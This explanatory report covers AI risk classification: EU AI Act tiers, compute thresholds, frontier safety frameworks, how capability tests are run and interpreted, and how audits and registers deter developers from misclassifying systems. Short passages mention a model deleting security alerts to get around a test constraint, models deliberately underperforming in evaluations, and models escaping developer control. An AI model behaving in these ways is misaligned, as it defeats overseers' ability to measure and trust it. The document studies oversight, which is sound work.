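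When customers can reconfigure a product, the examiner should test both the default settings and the riskiest settings the developer offers. Logs from several customers would then show how people use the product. If ranking is off by default but 70 of 100 customers have turned it on with the sales team's help, the developer can hardly claim that ranking isn't part of the intended purpose. If a single customer has written its own ranking code in breach of the contract, the developer's description may still be accurate, and the examiner should investigate the customer.

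Chat-based tools are harder to check because a recruiter can type "Which five should I interview?", and no settings file shows whether the tool will answer. The examiner has to ask the question in several different ways and see whether the tool refuses. This test is narrower than a capability evaluation, which measures the most a model can do, but its result can go out of date just as quickly. Examiners should record the model version, settings and date with every answer, and repeat the questions when the developer changes the model.

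## Tiers based on what a frontier model can do

The language model inside a hiring chatbot may also write code, explain chemistry and draft contracts for thousands of other customers. Because a general-purpose model like this has no single intended purpose that could determine its tier, regulators and developers look at how much computation went into training it, or at what it can do in tests.

These tiers apply to the model itself, while tiers based on intended purpose apply to the products built on it. *Risk Classification and Compliance of AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Schuster, Waidelich and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a procedure that separates high-risk systems from general-purpose models with and without "systemic risk", the AI Act's name for its higher tier of models. A hiring tool can be high-risk even if it runs on a small model, and the developer of a very powerful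 model has duties even if nobody uses it for hiring.

### Counting operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the higher tier, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

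A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. If the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial training data and fine-tune the model, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The Act's recitals count that extra work, but a developer who reported only the main training run would appear to be below the threshold.

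Still, compute is harder to misdescribe than a system's purpose, because training leaves bills and server logs. Its main weakness is that it measures capability only indirectly. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a proxy, and it is a rough one, because better data and training methods let newer models do more with the same number of operations, and a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one.

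### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

Frontier AI companies also publish frameworks that link safeguards to tested capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies. METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first edition in 2024.

The table shows how three of the frameworks worked in late 2025. Companies revise them often.

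| Company | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High mostly requires safeguards before release; Critical requires them during development too |
| Anthropic | Capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research, linked to "AI Safety Levels" | Stricter security and limits on use at each level |
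| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Security and deployment measures matched to the level |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

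In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It has none for harmful manipulation, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats this as a systemic risk. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means no test result can move a model into a higher tier for manipulation.

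### Choices behind a test result

A developer can't lower a capability tier just by restating what the model is for. But somebody still has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, and interpret the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a good place to see these choices because OpenAI explains many of them. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards.)

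OpenAI used three cybersecurity tests for this coding model. The model had to solve hacking puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications, and attack whole simulated networks in a test called Cyber Range. OpenAI acknowledges gaps in each test. The puzzles don't test a complete campaign, web applications are only one kind of target, and the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 web application challenges because of technical problems.

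Whether a model passes a test depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model passed a Cyber Range scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶) under this rule, compared with 5% if it had only one attempt. A reported failure therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

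Persistence in testing also matters. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and restarted the model when it stopped before solving one. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because users may later find better ways to get results from the same model.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared to do worse than other models, but it had refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals and partial answers as successes.

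Even a success may be open to interpretation. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to avoid triggering alarms. It triggered too many, but then found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and obtained the secret. After OpenAI removed this unintended route, the model failed on later attempts, and the results table lists the scenario as a failure. Another examiner could reasonably have counted the earlier attempt as a success, because a real network might have a similar weakness.

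Testers can also form different overall impressions of the same model. OpenAI called the Cyber Range results a clear step up from earlier models, while Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as materially similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular used different tests, and the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios.

An internal advisory group at OpenAI weighs the scores with other evidence, in what the company calls a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the tier. This discretion would give a developer who wanted a lower tier plenty of room to argue for one.

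A model may also perform below its ability in tests, sometimes deliberately, so even an honest report from its developer can understate what the model can do.

### What common benchmarks leave out

Developers often report scores on well-known benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Prandi and colleagues checked how far these cover the 13 capabilities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose five benchmarks that large developers commonly cite and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions. They then used a language model to label all 194,955 questions by what they test.

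| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

(The table leaves out four capabilities with between 11 and 277 questions each.)

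The largest number is misleading because most of the questions about media only describe an image in words, so they don't test whether a model can interpret one. Prandi and colleagues also looked for questions about misalignment, the tendency to pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. They found 813, but most of these test knowledge of ethical theories, and a misaligned model can answer such questions correctly.

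The zeros are less alarming than they look because these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Nobody would expect a multiple-choice exam to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks and acknowledge that developers also commission specialised tests, often confidentially. OpenAI didn't use any of the six benchmarks to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity.

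The study is still useful to an examiner. A developer's excellent scores on famous benchmarks provide almost no evidence about the capabilities that determine the tier, so they do little to support a claim of low risk.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The dispute was about which safeguards this tier required.

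The risk column of the Preparedness Framework's cybersecurity entry describes how a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. For High models, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition such as long-range autonomy.

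The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High tier was enough to trigger the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the wording mattered because California's SB 53 has required large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026, and a violation can cost millions of dollars. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

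In the system card, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that its internal experts' judgement supported the conclusion. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

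The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better, but OpenAI's isn't absurd. The risk column explains what the safeguards are for, and the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a possible argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. But that argument would normally go in a safeguards report, and OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use wasn't good enough for one because it reviewed activity only after the fact.

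OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capability, but it treated a lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to require the extra safeguards. The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model failed in Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which suggests that its autonomy was limited. Under the default for unanswered questions on a form, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards until it could measure autonomy properly.

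California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Frontier Governance Framework has since become OpenAI's official framework under the California law, while the older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. A similar complaint based on the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably be harder to bring.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements. Whether this followed the framework depends on whether "cannot rule out Critical" counts as Critical, and on when OpenAI specified the safeguards.

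OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra is also evidence that developers do not always seek the lowest tier, because OpenAI announced its suspicion a day after forming it and then gave the model its highest tier.

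### Assessors inside the companies

Outside experts can check a developer's account only if they can see more than the published version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had access to a draft of Anthropic's internal review and to five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

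METR ran a broader pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside assessors a more lasting role, as described in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026).

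| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor, in a secure environment on site |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

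Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

An assessor with this kind of access could find a test that the developer ran but didn't report, or learn that a "failure" came from a single attempt. But the agreed scope limits what the assessor can check. OpenAI describes the work as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That covers the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but an assessor may have no mandate to recheck a capability score. A report that appears after the release also can't affect the tier the model had at launch.

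Readers also need to know whether redactions hide anything important, because they can't judge the importance of a missing passage themselves. In its pilot report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### What an AI reader can find in a system card

Most outsiders will still know a model mainly from its system card. A language model could compare the card with the developer's framework and list any capability that determines the tier but has no test. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it should have found that OpenAI had no dedicated test of long-range autonomy.

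Bench-2-CoP gives some idea of how well this would work. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well with human experts on which capabilities a question tests, but it missed about a quarter of the labels the experts had assigned. A person should therefore check any test the model marks as missing, which is quick because a system card describes a few dozen tests at most.

An AI reader can also recalculate results. The GPT-5.3-Codex card lists a Cyber Range pass rate of 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a footnote. The table shows that the model passed 7 of 15 scenarios but never attempted four of them, so its pass rate on the 11 it attempted was 64%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the same 11, or 91%. Its lead on the scenarios both models attempted is about 27 percentage points, compared with 33 in the published pass rates.

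Software is also well suited to comparing versions of a framework. The 2025 Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the capabilities OpenAI tracks. The second cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework resembles the older High threshold but adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations". An AI reader can point out such changes, and a lawyer can decide whether they matter.

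An AI reader can't determine from documentation whether a model has a capability that nobody measured. If a system card has no test of self-replication, the reader should record "not measured" rather than "low risk", just as it should for a blank on the hiring tool's form. It also can't tell whether a developer left out a bad result or stopped testing too early.

The most useful output would be questions for the developer or an embedded assessor. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these could include "Which results would have convinced you that the model had long-range autonomy?" and "How many attempts did it get?"

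## Audits, penalties and public registers

A language model can write good questions for a developer, but a developer with something to hide can answer them falsely. Whether the developer lies depends partly on what it would lose if someone checked.

### When honesty pays

For a developer that cares only about money, an honest filing is the better choice if

audit probability × chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ saving from the lower tier

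An audit here means examining the product as well as the paperwork. The chance of detection is the share of such audits that uncover a misdescribed system's true tier. The loss is the fine plus any other cost the authority imposes.

Suppose the lower tier saves €40,000, close to the top of the range that Mills reports. The loss then has to be at least this large:

| Filings audited | Audits that detect the true tier | Loss needed |
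|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | €4 million |
| 2% | 80% | €2.5 million |
| 10% | 50% | €800,000 |
| 10% | 80% | €500,000 |

More and better audits can deter small firms that couldn't pay bigger fines. A company with €300,000 can't lose more than that, so a €4 million fine deters it no more than a €300,000 one. To deter this company, an authority whose audits catch 80% of misdescribed systems would have to audit about one filing in six.

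The table assumes that each developer runs the risk once. If the authority audits 2% of systems every year and detects half of the misdescribed systems it audits, a developer has about a 5% chance of getting caught within five years. A loss of about €820,000 is then enough to deter a developer who saves money only once. If the developer saves another €40,000 each year, most of that reduction in the required loss disappears.

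The formula leaves out reputation. Customers may drop a supplier that an authority has accused of hiding a ranking feature, so a well-known company may file honestly even if the fine is small. A little-known company has less to lose. The formula also leaves out conscience, and many people won't put a false statement in an official filing, whatever the odds of being caught.

Honest mistakes are a bigger omission. A project manager who forgot about the scoring feature wasn't weighing the fine against the gain, so a larger fine can only encourage more care next time. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 10% of the honest developers they audit and correctly accuse 80% of the dishonest ones, honesty lowers an audited developer's risk of being accused by only 70 percentage points, and the loss needed in the last row of the table rises to about €570,000. In an unclear case, such as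 the CV database with a filter, the two rates could be nearly equal, so a large fine would mostly punish developers for bad luck.

### Why some audits must be random

A developer cares about the chance that its own filing will be audited. At the agency with 1,000 submissions, after some developers have reworded their descriptions, the classifier flags 194 filings and clears 806. If the agency audits only the flagged filings, it audits 19% of the total, but a developer whose wording gets past the classifier has no chance of an audit, so no fine can deter it.

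The agency also never finds out what the classifier missed, because every miss is among the cleared filings. Its audits would confirm most of the flags, and officials could easily take this as proof that the classifier works. If they retrained the classifier on the audit results, the training data would include none of the systems it had missed.

Of the 806 cleared systems, 46 are truly high-risk, so randomly auditing 100 of them should find about six, if the audits are always correct. From six in 100, the agency would estimate that it had missed about 48 high-risk systems among the 806. Audits of flagged filings have confirmed another 154, so the estimated miss rate is 48 ÷ (48 + 154), or 24%, compared with a true rate of 23%.

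The estimate won't usually be that close. Finding six high-risk systems in 100 audits is compatible with anything from about 20 to 100 missed systems. Smaller samples are much worse, since 20 random audits would find no high-risk systems about 30% of the time.

Random audits also restore the deterrent. Each cleared filing now has a 12% chance of being audited. If real audits detect 80% of misdescribed systems, a loss of about €400,000 when caught is enough to make honest filing cheaper on average.

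At a day per product, 100 random audits take 100 working days, and about 94 of the audits will find nothing wrong. Audits of suspicious filings find far more per day, so an authority should do both. It can also audit some groups at a higher rate. If 200 of the cleared filings are for employment tools, where developers have more to gain, the authority could audit 40 of those and 60 of the other 606. Each missed system it finds in the first group stands for about five, and each one in the second group for about ten, so it can still estimate the total. This works only if every filing has some chance of selection and the authority makes the final choice by lottery.

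### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Authorities often rely on private auditors hired by the companies being audited. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and water. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

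The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these backchecks.
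4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, like the Colombian poverty scores just under 47. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. These firms knew how to measure pollution, so the old reports were wrong mainly because of the auditors' incentives.

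Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. For AI, the equivalent would be a developer removing the ranking feature once they can no longer rely on a friendly auditor.

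Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because backchecks do little if factories still prefer lenient auditors, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

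Better auditors can't help with companies that never enter the audit system. About 30% of the factories submitted no audit report in a typical year, and the new system made no clear difference to that share. Some of these factories had closed or argued that the rule didn't cover them.

An AI system's risk tier is also harder to backcheck than chimney emissions, because two lawyers may disagree in good faith about whether a task is "preparatory", while two laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney. An authority that pays auditors for accuracy should therefore base the bonus on factual findings, such as whether a match score sets the order of applicants, and not on the legal conclusion.

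### Enforcement of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

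*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the review, reports that the department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

Some of the 17 potential breaches might be lawful, but even if only half are real, the department missed most of them. If all 17 are real, it detected about 6% of them. With a €40,000 saving and a 10% audit rate, a 6% detection rate would require a loss of almost €7 million. The New York law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost about $550,000. Employers' savings under this law are surely different, but the penalty would still have to make up for a very low chance of detection.

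The failure looks easy to fix. The documents were public, and the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it or consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would reveal information that no published summary contains.

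Both reviews looked only at companies that had published an audit. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool publishes nothing. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* describes a study that attributes low compliance partly to employers' broad discretion over whether the law covers their tools. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

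An employer can take its hiring tool outside the law's scope by writing that its recruiters "consider the score alongside other factors". The only way to tell whether that statement is true is to compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions.

### Article 80 and the fines

The EU's AI Act has a procedure for developers who wrongly exempt their own systems. It is in Article 80, and in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke it works as follows:

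1. A national authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk evaluates it against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the developer to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline.
3. A developer that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system's sale or have it withdrawn.
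4. A developer that misclassified the system in order to get around the requirements faces a fine as well.

A developer who says it made a mistake and then complies on time therefore pays no fine under Article 80 unless the authority establishes that it meant to avoid the rules. Its loss in the deterrence formula is close to zero, because it has only paid its compliance costs late and has had a few years of sales in the meantime.

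Even good detection may therefore deter little if intent is hard to prove. Suppose an authority audits 10% of exempted systems and finds the true tier 80% of the time, but can prove intent in only one in ten of the cases it uncovers. If the fine is the only loss, it has to be €5 million to deter gaming, ten times what it would have to be if the authority didn't need to prove intent. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot who went on trial, even though there was a record of the pilots' chat messages.

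Still, fining every developer who got the tier wrong would be hard to defend while experts disagree about the answers. It would be better to collect evidence of what the developer knew. Developers must write up their reasoning for an exemption before the product goes on sale, and authorities can demand to see it. If a developer discussed the match score in that document but left it out of the filing, forgetfulness would be a weak explanation. A false answer to a specific question on the form would be similar evidence.

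Article 80 doesn't mention random selection, and its requirement of "sufficient reason" could be read to rule it out. But its last paragraph lets authorities carry out "appropriate checks", using in particular the information in the EU's database of AI systems. An authority could probably draw a random sample for these checks and open a formal evaluation only if a check found a problem. Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the requirements a developer would be avoiding don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

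### The register of exempted systems

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that developers who use the Article 6(3) exemption should no longer have to register their systems in the EU database. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal but agreed to shorten the entry.

Supporters of ending registration argue that it burdens companies whose products aren't dangerous. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, Morrison Foerster welcomed the proposal as relief for "a vast number of businesses", on the grounds that exempted systems pose no significant risk. That is true of systems that deserve the exemption, but whether a system deserves it is what an authority would want to check. The complaint about paperwork still has some merit, because a developer determined to mislead an authority can fill in a short form as easily as an honest developer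 can.

EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection board and data protection supervisor, opposed the change in a joint opinion, arguing that it would weaken accountability and tempt developers to claim the exemption unduly to avoid public scrutiny. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists further objections from the opinion, including that companies buying AI systems would find it harder to check what they were getting. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised the Commission's wider package of digital reforms for one-sided estimates of the savings and warned that several amendments could create loopholes.

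The legislators kept the registration duty because they considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Registration also gives authorities a list of exempted systems, which they need to draw a random sample of them. If it had ended, authorities would have had to search the market for products whose developers had privately decided that the rules didn't apply.

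The European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026) shows what the register now asks for:

| Item | High-risk system | Exempted system |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and other identifying references | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Condition of Article 6(3) relied on | n/a | Yes |
| Inputs and operating logic | Yes | No |
| Countries where the system is on sale | Yes | No |
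| Instructions for use | Yes, with exceptions for policing and migration | No |

The developer of the hypothetical hiring tool could enter "organises applications for recruiters" and name condition (a). The developer doesn't have to explain why the tool meets that condition, so an examiner who reads only the register would learn almost nothing about whether it does.

The register entry is still a useful starting point. It commits the developer to one public description, which customers and competitors can also read, and some of them know that the tool ranks people. An authority can also look for copied wording in a single place.

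A larger gap is that some developers may be able to avoid registering at all. The registration duty covers systems that serve a use listed in Annex III but claim an exemption. A developer that describes its hiring tool as general document management software can argue that it serves no listed use and so doesn't need to be registered. If registering reliably leads to an audit, some developers will prefer that argument. Random checks therefore need to include some products that aren't in the database, perhaps from app stores and software directories, as Freyer and colleagues did with health apps.

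### "High-impact" AI in US agencies

American federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and each agency decides which of its uses count as "high-impact". Those uses need extra safeguards, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. Although agencies mostly classify tools they use rather than products they sell, they too can save work by choosing the lower category.

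In 2025, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445 (12.3%) were high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The year before, 351 uses (16.5%) were in the equivalent category. Much of the drop in share probably comes from the change in definition. The Biden administration's category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers AI that serves as "the principal basis" for one.

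The wording matters a great deal for tools that advise a person. If a public employer used the hypothetical hiring tool, the answer might depend on the rule:

| Rule | The tool falls under the stricter rules if its output | Result for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Materially influences a hiring decision | Covered |
| US agencies, 2024 | Controls or significantly influences the outcome | Probably covered |
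| US agencies, 2025 | Is the principal basis for the outcome | Arguable, because a recruiter also reads the CVs |
| New York City | Is the only basis, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a person | Arguable, depending on how the employer weighs the score |

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those in the stricter category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved out, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One group of these tools helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Only eight uses moved into the stricter category. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

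The new rule is narrower, so even honest officials would have moved more uses down than up. The split of 32 downgrades to eight upgrades would be suspicious if the rule had stayed the same. The downgrades are good evidence that a change of wording lowers tiers while the software stays the same, but they don't show that any agency misapplied the new wording.

More worryingly, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact even though the rules presume they are, about one for every four that got the label. Many again cited the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thought the wording might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She suggested asking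 whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to establish.

Agencies had until early April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses into line with the minimum safeguards or stop using them. Around then, several edited their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. The timing also suggests that some may have removed it to avoid the requirements, but the deadline could have prompted officials to reread their entries and make honest corrections. FedScoop did not report how many labels were removed. An auditor would want to know whether the tool, or the way staff used it, had changed by the time the label was removed.

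Differences between agencies' counts are hard to interpret. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026), including a voice bot for its call centres. The Department of Health and Human Services reported more AI uses than any other agency but labelled very few as high-impact. The two departments may use AI differently, or one may read the rule more strictly. NASA first identified three uses as possibly high-impact and ended up with one, which it attributes to the large share of research projects in its inventory.

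Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed uses labeled high-impact lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies could apparently accept the label without completing the extra paperwork, which weakens the case that they were avoiding the label to save effort, at least before the April deadline.

The inventories also have gaps that would hide under-classification. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete entries in an earlier round. Some agencies still don't give each use a permanent identifier, so a renamed tool can drop out of a year-to-year comparison. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, lets agencies certify many uses of ordinary commercial AI on a form without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. An agency that wrongly decides a commercial tool isn't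 high-impact may leave no individual entry for anyone to question.

New York City similarly relies on its departments to report their own AI tools, according to a separate state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, which is welcome but doesn't show how many went unreported.

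None of this proves that federal agencies under-classify their AI on purpose. An outside body could check whether they under-classify it at all by measuring how often officials departed from the software's suggestions in the 110 rejected cases and in a random sample of ordinary ones. If a benefits office follows the score in 98 of 100 cases, the score is the principal basis for its decisions, even if the inventory classifies it differently.

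### Complaints and whistleblowers

An audit programme covers a few products a year, but customers and employees see AI products every day. Users were the first to report AI scribes that suggested diagnoses. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company that has grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

Even a modest chance of a complaint reduces the loss needed to deter a developer. With a 2% chance of an audit and a 50% chance that the audit detects the violation, the developer must stand to lose €4 million to offset a €40,000 saving. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that somebody reports the developer, and that the authority confirms 80% of justified reports. The total chance of getting caught rises from 1% to about 5%, and the loss needed falls to about €800,000.

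People with good reason to complain about an AI system often don't know how it was used. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the recruiter opened only the top 40 CVs. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, but only if the system is high-risk. An employer that trusts the developer's exemption will assume that it owes the applicant no explanation, which makes the under-classification harder for applicants to discover.

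Competitors are better placed to notice and report this. A company that has paid for full compliance can see that a rival sells the same ranking feature without it, and has a strong reason to object. It may also exaggerate, so the authority should treat its complaint as a reason to test the product, not as evidence of what the product does.

Complaints also have to reach someone who can act on them. In New York, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, so a low number of complaints was poor evidence of how many employers were breaking the rules.

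Whistleblowers can supply evidence of intent, which is the hardest evidence for auditors to get. An engineer may know that the scoring feature still runs, and may have the email in which a manager asked for a description that avoids the word "rank". An authority needs this kind of proof to impose a fine under Article 80 when the developer claims to have made a mistake. Article 87 extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. These protections will probably be less effective in an eight-person company, where everyone can guess who made the report.

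Authorities should keep the results of complaint-led audits separate from those of random ones. Complaints tend to concern popular products and visible failures, so an authority that pooled the two would get the wrong miss rate.
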